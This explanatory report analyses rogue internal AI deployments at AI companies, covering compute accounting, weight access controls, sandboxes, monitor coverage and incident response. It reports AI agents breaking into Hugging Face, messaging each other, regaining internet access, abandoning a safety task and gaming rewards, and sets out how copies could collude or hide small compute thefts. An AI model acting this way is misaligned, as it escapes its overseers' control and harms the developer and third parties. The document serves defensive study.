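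Those reasons suggest that the monitoring helps, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it helps only a little. Its description suggests that this is because employees who might come across something odd during other work are a less dependable safeguard than a routine check of every job against an approved purpose. They would quickly notice 50,000 missing accelerators but would be very unlikely to notice ten.

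Anthropic also considers a rogue deployment with no accelerators of its own. The AI would instead send requests to the company's existing model servers through privileged access that avoids some of the usual safeguards. Every accelerator would then be running an approved job, so the company would have to account for individual requests to find the rogue ones. Anthropic says a "moderate number" of its staff do work that could lead them to notice high volumes of this unwanted traffic, compared with "many" who could notice unauthorized use of accelerators.

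The rating covers only deployments that last at least a few days. Anthropic treats shorter ones as a form of targeted interference with safety research, which would include Shlegeris's hour on ten accelerators. A longer deployment is easier to catch because the AI has to get past both the company's current safeguards and those it adds later. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview probably could not act coherently and covertly for months, and that each attempt to get around a new safeguard would give security or compute monitoring another chance to catch it.

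Anthropic considered it at least somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would start a rogue deployment merely to finish a task, for example to get around a limit on how many requests it could make. A model with that motive might not hide the extra job, in which case simple accounting would find it.

"Weak" seems a fair rating for small deployments and for those that work through existing servers. It looks too pessimistic for deployments using anything near a quarter of the company's compute, as long as people still keep track of the accelerators. But Anthropic's assessment covered one model in April. By August the company had raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

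### When AIs run most of the research

Greenblatt thinks the severe case is most plausible once AIs run most of a company's research. People would then know much less about what each job was for, so the company might fail to notice so much missing compute.

Companies had not reached that point in late 2026, but they were moving towards it quickly. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February (IT之家). The scale behind the figure runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

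Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in internal work records, messages and documents from July. Claude investigated how each type of task was done, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was, so the index is partly Claude's account of its own role. The index also measures how much of the work AI leads, which may differ a lot from how much of the compute AI directs, because a single training run can use more accelerators than thousands of small coding tasks.

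Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on very little history, since the index was below 1% as recently as February, and the tasks that remain may be the ones that need the most judgment. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is a little later, in March 2028. According to OpenAI's September account of its research, people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If those decisions cover the largest uses of compute, an AI could get a quarter of the company's accelerators only by taking them from projects that people had chosen and were presumably following.

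METR's work at Anthropic gives more reason to expect the condition to be met soon. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's figure for the acceleration fell from about twice the previous pace to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%, because companies have a strong incentive to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive, and the extra compute deserves some of the credit. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already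 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Faster research does not in itself make a large theft possible, though, because staff could still know what every big job was for. Greenblatt's argument depends on people losing track of this, and there is less evidence about whether that happens. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether oversight can keep up with faster research, and they propose metrics that would. For rogue deployments, a useful metric would be the share of compute whose purpose a named person could explain without asking an agent.

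This share may be falling. The Rundown AI reports that in August, OpenAI's experimenters each ran more experiments on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had more compute. Agents at OpenAI now do more of the troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs, and Udinmwen puts their success rate on training-run checks at 79%. At Anthropic, agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家. To follow them all, each member of a staff of 5,000 would have had to read more than 200,000 decisions.

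A quarter of the compute is also a very demanding standard. An AI would not need to run most of the research to take 1% or 2% of the accelerators, because ordinary errors and rapid growth could hide a loss that small even at a company where people still made all the important decisions. Theft of several thousand accelerators could therefore become feasible well before the severe case does.

The severe case becomes much more likely if agents take over the accounting too. When agents propose experiments, estimate the compute needed, run the experiments and explain any overruns, the company is only comparing some agents' estimates with other agents' reports. If those agents are copies of the same misaligned model, the two sets of figures could match while a quarter of the accelerators did something else. To prevent this, people would need to keep control of large compute allocations and check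 them against meters that agents cannot alter, even after agents have become better than people at nearly everything else in the process.

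## Restricting access to weights, machines and permissions

Most ways to keep agents from reading the weights or running unapproved programs are ordinary corporate security measures, which companies already use against dishonest and careless employees.

Security specialists call such an employee an insider, a person who misuses access that an organisation has trusted them with. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, argues that the definition works just as well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Delaney and colleagues likewise assess both rogue employees and misbehaving models by their means, motive and opportunity. Access restrictions reduce opportunity, so they can work even if nobody knows whether a model is misaligned.

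In *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, Shlegeris contrasts how a company like Facebook treats its users and its engineers. Users need only a few functions, so software can enforce fixed limits on them. Engineers have to change the software itself, so the company relies on colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands. Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often imagined treating AI agents like users, but he guessed that agents would need access more like an engineer's. If he is right, fixed limits will cover only part of what agents do.

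### Weights that agents can use but not read

Shlegeris's twenty-line script cannot load the model's weights if agents can reach the model only through a service that accepts and returns text. To set this up, the company encrypts the stored weights, gives the decryption keys only to designated servers, and lets those servers run only approved software.

This only slightly inconveniences staff and agents who write ordinary code, prepare data or analyse results. It is much more inconvenient for those who train the model further, study its internal workings or improve the software that runs it, since they usually need the weights themselves. The company could offer training as a service too, with researchers submitting data and settings to protected servers that store the result. But a researcher who wanted to try a new training method would have to wait until the service supported it, or test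 the method on a smaller and less sensitive model. Somebody also has to maintain the protected servers, and if agents do it, they need the access that the arrangement was meant to take away.

Companies have been tightening access to model weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres from hostile states, said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states that the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and logs access to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Encryption protects against a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer, but not against an agent working in a job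 that is allowed to decrypt the weights. Weight restrictions also cover only rogue deployments that load their own copy of the model.

### Why limits on outgoing data don't stop an internal copy

Anthropic lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its most notable security controls. These limits make stealing a large model's weights slow, because the weights take up several terabytes. Suppose the weights are two terabytes and the company lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the cluster. Copying them out would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, and would leave no bandwidth for anything else. This is why Shlegeris is optimistic about preventing weight exfiltration with simple measures.

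In a rogue internal deployment, the weights move from storage to accelerators over the internal network, as they do in every authorised deployment, so none of those two terabytes has to leave the company. The internal network has to be fast for the company to work at all. At 100 gigabytes a second, the weights would load in 20 seconds.

The cap would also do little to isolate the copy once it was running. If 20 rogue agents each wrote 200 characters a second, their text would total about 14 megabytes an hour, or 1.4% of the allowance. An outside hacker could therefore control the copy remotely without coming near the limit.

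Restricting where data can go is more useful here than restricting how much can leave. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI describes limiting research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and preventing jobs from changing their own network boundaries, in its August 2026 report on an incident in which its models reached outside systems during testing. These restrictions make work harder for researchers when an experiment needs a new dataset or software package from the internet. OpenAI's riskiest jobs may use only a service that stores copies of online material, and its other research jobs need case-by-case permission to fetch live pages.

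A rogue copy behind such a barrier would struggle to rent servers or attack other companies, but it could still sabotage research on the cluster where it runs. To restrict it there, the company needs barriers inside its own network. Anthropic separates environments of different sensitivity, so that someone who breaks into one cannot easily move to the next. A company could use the same method to stop most of its machines from reaching the weights. It can't put these barriers between the machines in a training cluster, though, because they constantly send weights to each other.

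### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to model weights, and OpenAI's framework also lists approval by several people. This protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. As one commenter on Shlegeris's comparison pointed out, it also slows people down, which makes major damage harder to do.

The protection depends on the reviewer being independent. If one employee in 100 is a spy and the company picks each reviewer at random, a spy's request has about a 1% chance of reaching another spy. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the misaligned model that made the request, the chance of collusion could be close to 100%. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* treats this as the most important difference between human spies and scheming AIs. It is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's staff are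 spies, but a model that schemes in one context may well be scheming in all of them.

So the second approver should be a person, or at least a different model that the company has better reason to trust. But human review is expensive. If 10,000 agents each made one request a day and each request took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Reviewers with that workload would also be tempted to approve whatever looked routine. A company can avoid these problems by making requests rare, but that is impractical if thousands of agents need weights.

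Approval also usually covers access, not how the agent uses it afterwards. A reviewer might correctly decide that an agent needs the weights for a training experiment, but that approval doesn't stop the agent from loading them into a different program an hour later.

### Separate identities and narrow permissions for agents

If an agent works through its user's account, it can do whatever the user can do, and the logs may not show which of them took a given action. Companies can instead give each agent its own identity, with permissions that cover one task and then expire. Commenters on Shlegeris's comparison discussed one arrangement in which a coding agent can read parts of the codebase, test changes in an isolated copy and propose them, but cannot approve or deploy them.

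One commenter thought companies would do much of this anyway, since most software firms already keep developers away from production databases for fear of accidents. Another guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of agents with no more than 20% of the access. Troubleshooting is harder to do with limited access. The Claude agent that found the faulty setting in Anthropic's training jobs needed access to many of them because nobody knew where the fault was.

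Anthropic's experience so far favours Shlegeris's view. In April, Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but staff occasionally gave it relatively sensitive internal access. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, so limited permissions alone could not rule any of them out. By August, OpenAI was tightening permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

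Permissions designed for people can also allow agents to do too much. Anthropic requires users of its most privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen password. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that hour.

Credentials can also give more access than anyone intended. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of that report, notes that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never got the weights. A key that worked only for the models they were labelling data for would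 have exposed much less.

Narrow permissions are weakest when agents cooperate. If one agent can read the weights, another can start jobs and a third can edit the scheduler's rules, together they can do what none of them could do alone. Companies divide duties among people for this reason, but people have different interests, and copies of a model may not. As one commenter put it, an accountant and an electrician would find it much easier to cheat you if they shared a brain. Anthropic thinks copies of Mythos Preview would struggle to coordinate a complex plan, because they would have to communicate through messages and code that monitors or employees might read.

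### Isolated environments for training and testing

During training and testing, models run a lot of code that nobody has checked. Companies run that code in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be isolated from the rest of the cluster. If the isolation holds, a model in a sandbox can't start a copy of itself, because it can't reach the weights or any spare accelerators.

Isolation depends on many settings being right at once. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview might be able to exploit. The company now uses its models to search for such weaknesses, which works only if those models honestly report what they find.

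OpenAI's new design assumes that one barrier will eventually fail. It runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and restricts their network access at two independent layers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its models to test these barriers regularly, because ordinary changes to a large system often open gaps by accident. When Anthropic staff change infrastructure code, automatic tests check, for example, that two machines that should not be able to communicate still can't. These tests help maintain what Greenblatt calls internal security invariants.

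Building all this has taken time away from research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. OpenAI used the pause partly to strengthen its research environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August.

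Sandboxes suit training and testing because a model learning to fix a bug doesn't need access to the company's cluster. They suit an agent that runs experiments less well, because it needs that access. Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents with either some form of sandbox or an automatic filter that blocks risky actions. It had tested neither against the threats in its April assessment, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards.

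### Approval before a job starts

A scheduler that rejects jobs without an owner and a purpose can also check what program a job will run. The company keeps a list of programs that people have reviewed and lets only those load the weights. A rogue agent might then still start a job, but the job could not run the model.

Software that serves a finished model changes slowly enough for this to be practical. Research code may change several times a day, and the purpose of an experiment is often to try out new code. Anthropic's employees review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. Those codebases hold most of the important code for model development and infrastructure but only some of the research code, so the rest of the research code can miss that review.

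It would be better for a company to require approval for any job that reads a powerful model's weights, whatever the job's size, than to require it only for large jobs. If the company ran 20,000 jobs a day and 1% were large, requiring approval only for those would give staff a manageable 200 to review. But the other 19,800 would start automatically, and a rogue deployment on ten accelerators could be among them. Requiring approval based on access to weights would let experiments on small models run without it, though an agent could still misuse an approved job.

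### How secure developers say they are

The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL3 stops organised cybercriminals and insiders, and SL5 stops a top-priority operation by a hostile state. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one expert's informal estimate from a year and a half ago.

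Anthropic says its security is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. That would put the company a little short of SL3 on RAND's scale, because SL3 includes insiders and Anthropic covers only unsophisticated ones. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August risk report that no leading developer can yet stop the attackers its own security isn't meant to stop. OpenAI's framework instead cites international standards and outside audits, which can show that a company manages security properly but not which attackers could get through.

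Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Several of the ten would do little against a rogue internal deployment. For example, one control allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, but a rogue copy would run on the cluster.

RAND's scale also measures protection against theft, so a company with a high rating might still be unable to prevent an unauthorised copy on its own machines. Thiergart thinks SL5 would have to protect against both, which would mean treating the models as possible insiders and containing them well enough that they couldn't quickly take control of a data centre. Thiergart expects such containment to provide extra time, but doesn't expect it to hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely.

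In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to have complete central records of critical AI development by January 2027 and to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The company considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on its own schedule the main security work could finish months after such automation arrives. Anthropic will grade itself on these public goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

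### What it costs in research speed

The work so far has taken a lot of staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A two-week pause like OpenAI's uses about 4% of a year.

Permanent restrictions could delay research more than these temporary efforts, because they slow every later experiment. If waiting for approvals and working around missing permissions wasted 10% of all research labour but left compute unchanged, software progress would slow by about 6% under the formula that Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt. The slowdown would be larger if agents did most of the research and people had to approve many of their steps, because the agents would spend much of their time waiting.

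Stricter measures would be even more burdensome. Thiergart thinks that dividing staff into sealed groups, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much for AI companies to accept. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It has since built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and plans to isolate some of the systems that run its models soon. Isolation would make theft and remote control much harder, but the company would still need to separately restrict what an agent already working inside could run.

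### Are defences against people enough?

Shlegeris guesses that defences against rogue employees and hackers might mostly suffice against scheming AIs of roughly human ability, and there is a good case for this. A server that blocks requests to release the weights will do so whether the request comes from a person or an AI agent. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* calls the potential insider risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

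In some ways agents are easier to guard against than human spies. Redwood Research notes that spies can go home, study the company's defences, meet each other and get help from a foreign government. A company can control what an agent reads and keep its copies apart. It can also offer an agent fake opportunities to misbehave, erase its memory and repeat the test with small changes. Unlike catching one spy, which may leave the rest in place, catching one scheming model can reveal a great deal about every other copy.

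But several defences against people work only because of how people behave. An employee caught trying to steal weights will probably lose their job and may go to prison, which deters most attempts and prevents second ones. These penalties don't deter an agent, which has no career or liberty to lose. Dismissing one of 100 developers costs a company 1% of its developers, but if one of 100 identical agents misbehaves, withdrawing the model removes all of them. Managers may prefer to fix the gap the agent found and keep using the model, which gives it a chance to find another.

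Agents also take far more actions than people, which gives them more ordinary work in which to hide a harmful step. A model with "roughly human ability" at research may be better than that at hacking. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview "not fully reliable" at tasks that take a specialist hours or days, but very capable at cybersecurity and therefore better than earlier models at getting around restrictions.

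The biggest problem is that companies have not finished building the defences Shlegeris had in mind. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuous access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. An agent that runs training experiments could easily fit that description, and Anthropic's weight security is not designed to stop even human insiders of this kind.

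Redwood later compared spies with schemers (deceptively misaligned models) and concluded that defences against spies would not be enough against schemers, although many could be extended to help. It put the chance that foreign governments will try to steal the technology at about 80% and the chance of schemers at about 25%, but considered schemers the worse problem if they appear. A company that gave AIs nearly all the sensitive work would reduce the risk from spies, because few employees would have anything to steal, but a misaligned model would then have access to almost everything.

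Shlegeris's suggestion is therefore most plausible for agents that never need to read the weights or choose what runs on an accelerator. For those agents, a company can enforce fixed limits and have people approve occasional exceptions. The suggestion is much less plausible for agents that develop new training methods or maintain the software that runs the model, because their ordinary work requires the access they would need to start a rogue deployment. The company can restrict which of these agents get that access and for how long, but it also has to monitor what they do with it.

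## Reviewing agents' work and stopping a deployment once found

A company reviews agents' work by recording their activity and using automated reviewers to flag some of it for people to investigate. If those people find something wrong, they withdraw the agent's access. The company can review actions after an agent has taken them, or it can hold risky actions until a reviewer approves them.

### Review after the fact

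An agent's transcript records its instructions, its commands and their results, and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A monitoring model checks the transcript and flags signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's monitors look for misconduct including deception, cheating, sabotage, copying of data and attempts to bypass security. People then investigate the most serious flags.

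The agent keeps working during this kind of review, so research is hardly slowed. The review can also cover a large amount of work. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. People reading them at five minutes each would have needed more than 380 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

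The drawback is that people may not learn of the harm until long after it happens. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

A record of agents' work also doesn't help until somebody reads it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned blog commentary on the company's August report, describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. One agent had misgivings about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and said so in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. Although the agents had hidden nothing, the automated scores that staff were watching stayed normal, and three days passed before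 someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

### Holding an action until someone approves it

Blocking review happens before an action takes effect. Anthropic now runs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, during its internal cybersecurity evaluations. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user.

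A company can also hold back a whole model until it passes a review. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A day is too short to test how a model behaves on very long tasks, so this kind of approval cannot replace reviewing the model's work.

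Blocking reduces an agent's output more than later review does, because the agent has to wait. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds. An automatic check that takes one second would reduce its output by a sixth. If instead a person had to approve one action in 1,000 and took 20 minutes to reply, the agent would work for about 83 minutes and then wait for 20, losing about a fifth of its time. With 10,000 such agents, staff would receive about 5,800 requests an hour. Even if each request took only two minutes to read, this would occupy almost 200 people around the clock.

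A false alarm in later review wastes an investigator's time, but one from a blocking classifier that ends the task also wastes the agent's work. It therefore makes sense to hold only actions that would be hard to undo, such as copying weights or changing who has access to them, and to review the rest afterwards. Models can make most of the decisions, and people can handle the doubtful ones.

Blocking is harder to use during training. If blocked actions lower a model's reward, training may teach the model to evade the classifier rather than to refrain from misconduct. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive.

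### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

A monitor can catch misconduct only in work that it reads. If misconduct is equally likely in all work, the chance of catching a given instance is the share of work the monitor reads multiplied by its detection rate on that work. A monitor that detects 95% of the misconduct in what it reads, but reads the work of only 80% of the company's agents, will catch 76% overall. Raising its detection rate to 99% would bring this to only 79%, while raising its coverage to 95% would bring it to 90%.

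Misconduct may also be concentrated in activity that nobody monitors. By July 2026 OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations from which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. However accurate the monitors were, they could not catch misconduct in those evaluations. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it paid the least attention to evaluations run by outside partners.

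Gaps in monitoring can also leave a company unable to work out what happened. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* mentions an agent the company wasn't monitoring that deleted a large number of tasks. Without logs of its work, staff could not tell what it had been trying to do. In another case, a setting meant for internal tests turned off both a filter for dangerous biological content and the record of what the filter would have flagged, and nobody noticed for 11 months. The commentary sensibly recommends keeping logs running whatever happens to the blocking system, and regularly testing monitors with something they should catch, because a lack of alerts could mean that a monitor is broken.

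To catch rogue internal deployments, a company has to monitor its machines as well as its agents. Reading every authorised agent's transcript might reveal one of them starting an unauthorised copy. Once the copy was running, though, the company would have to find it by other means, such as compute accounting, sensors on each machine that check for unusual programs or sudden gains in permissions, and records of network traffic and account use. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are expanding this kind of monitoring. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which would prevent rogue deployments caused by carelessness.

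### From an alert to a repaired system

Suppose a program triggers an alert by loading model weights outside the approved software. Responders first have to confirm that something is wrong by finding the job's owner, asking what it is for and reading the running code. This is easier if they know about earlier alerts. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the response to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. A security tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

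Responders can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for longer. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

Next, responders contain the deployment by cutting its machines off from the internet, the stored weights and the rest of the cluster. They can do this while the program is still running, which preserves the contents of the machines' memory as evidence. If data is already leaving, though, they may have to stop everything immediately, even though they will then know less about what happened.

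Responders then revoke every password and key that the rogue copy could have used, and delete any accounts it created. Revoking access to the weights prevents new copies from loading, but a running copy already has the weights in its accelerators' memory. Responders must also stop its jobs and any scheduled jobs that might restart it, and search for other copies. If the model itself seems to be at fault, the company can withdraw it completely. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that did most of the hacking in July.

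Checking what the copy altered may take much longer than stopping it. Investigators compare code, data and settings with versions they know are clean, and they need logs that the copy could not have edited. Outsiders can help, since a company may be reluctant to find more damage. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its account of what the models did on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. METR and Redwood Research separately examined the models' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) raises questions, including why the two groups had only six days at OpenAI's offices and why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

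Finally, the company restores what it can. For a training run, this means returning to a version saved before the problem began. Anthropic did this in February, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. If a rogue deployment had been altering training data for two months, the company would have to discard two months of training or find every alteration.

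Restoring a service too soon can undo the earlier steps. On 6 July OpenAI put a rebuilt version of a compromised internal service back into use, after removing exposed credentials and fixing one known vulnerability. OpenAI's evaluations resumed, and within two days agents had regained internet access through the service. Fortune also asks why OpenAI did not stop the evaluations and pause training once it discovered that agents were exchanging messages.

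### How quickly companies now plan to respond

OpenAI's response on 19 July shows why acting quickly matters. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Two hours and 40 minutes later, agents were reading hundreds of stored passwords and keys. Responders did not start stopping the evaluation runs until five and a half hours after the alert, and an administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon remained active for another eight hours. Part of the delay came from working out what to stop, because the alert concerned unusual account activity and responders connected it to the evaluations only later.

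OpenAI has since set a target for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is an important change because agents should no longer keep running past that deadline while people investigate.

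OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page quickly, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It will set clearer rules on which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

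OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had not acted on several earlier warnings.

Anthropic emphasised blocking agents' actions more than setting deadlines for human response. It has added a classifier like the one in its evaluations to its riskier training environments, and it has extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its strongest agents. Its late-August announcement gives no target for how quickly people must respond to an alert. Such a target matters less where the classifier has already ended the task, but it still matters for everything Anthropic reviews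 afterwards. OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment, as Anthropic had done with 150 engineers in the spring, but neither company's August announcement gives the number of people on call.

These arrangements work better against authorised agents that misbehave than against rogue deployments. OpenAI's planned shutdown tools, for example, will let responders stop evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or test. An unauthorised copy of a model might not be labelled in any of these ways, in which case responders would have to find the machines it was running on to stop it.

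### When switching it off would come too late

An internal deployment is easier to shut down reliably than an external one because the company can turn off its whole data centre as a last resort, though Shlegeris warned in Redwood Research's essay that this would be expensive. If someone runs stolen weights on rented machines in several countries, the developer may never find all the machines.

A company that turns off all its accelerators doesn't need to know which jobs are rogue, so this works even when the search for individual copies has failed. The shutdown would have to include every site and cloud provider the company uses. If accelerators cost $3 an hour, turning off 200,000 of them would waste about $14 million of computing a day, and customers might lose service.

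Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separates reversible from irreversible threats and classes both persistent rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration as irreversible, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz describes the same grouping in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This grouping need not contradict Shlegeris, because Anthropic does not claim that a rogue copy would be impossible to switch off. In the wording that the LessWrong commentary quotes, Anthropic claims that "catastrophic harm from irreversible threats" arising from internal use "is likely to be mitigated". It names the two kinds of deployment as the likely routes to such harm, and expects to stop a rogue copy before it does catastrophic damage.

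The two positions are compatible because Shlegeris was writing about stopping the copy, while Anthropic's category concerns whether the company could undo what the copy had done. This distinction affects how much a company can rely on later review. For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors are running, and that the company would catch at least one and deal with the problem. Catching a later attempt doesn't help if an earlier one has already caused irreversible harm.

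Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, because it had missed its models' unintended internet access across a very large number of evaluation runs. He accepts that a rogue deployment demanding enough to meet Anthropic's definition would probably be detected, but adds that "the catch is obvious", presumably meaning that smaller deployments wouldn't meet the definition. In April that definition covered only deployments lasting at least a few days. A company that reliably stopped unauthorised copies within hours would never have a rogue deployment under that definition, but a copy might need only a few hours to do something permanent.

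Copying the weights out of the cluster is the clearest case of harm that could be done before responders act. If the weights are two terabytes and one gigabyte can leave the cluster every second, the whole model could be copied out in 33 minutes. OpenAI's procedure could take an hour, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision. A cap of one gigabyte an hour would stretch the copying to 2,000 hours, so limits on outgoing data help keep an internal copy where the company can shut it down.

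A rogue copy can also do lasting harm without moving its weights. It could publish dangerous information, or break into another organisation's systems and leave programs running there. Turning off the developer's data centre would not remove anything the copy had left elsewhere. In July, OpenAI could stop its own evaluations, but Hugging Face still had to repair its servers.

Some changes a rogue copy makes inside the company would survive a shutdown but can sometimes be reversed. The copy might create hidden accounts, plant a flaw in security software or corrupt the training data for the next model. These changes are stored on disk, so they could take effect when the machines came back on. The company could reverse them if it found them and had clean copies to restore. But if it had already trained a successor on the corrupted data and released the weights to the public, it could not recall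 the weights.

In the severe case, where the AI can tamper with any code in the data centre, responders couldn't rely on software commands to stop it. They could still cut the power if people controlled the switches and no agent had permission to override them. Restarting would be harder, because the AI might have tampered with the code, the backups and the tools for checking them. The company would need at least one set of records and clean software that its agents had never been able to alter.

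## What assessments and incidents have shown

None of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 was a large rogue internal deployment. One at Anthropic fits the definition on a small scale, and one at OpenAI came close to fitting it on a much larger scale. METR's work in February and March had already suggested that models could start a rogue deployment but could not keep it going once a company was determined to find and stop it.

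### METR's assessment of four companies

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff use those models. METR looked at all the agents working inside each company, whereas most risk assessments look at a single model when a company releases it. METR's approach suits this threat better because an unreleased model can run inside a company for weeks before outsiders hear of it.

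METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

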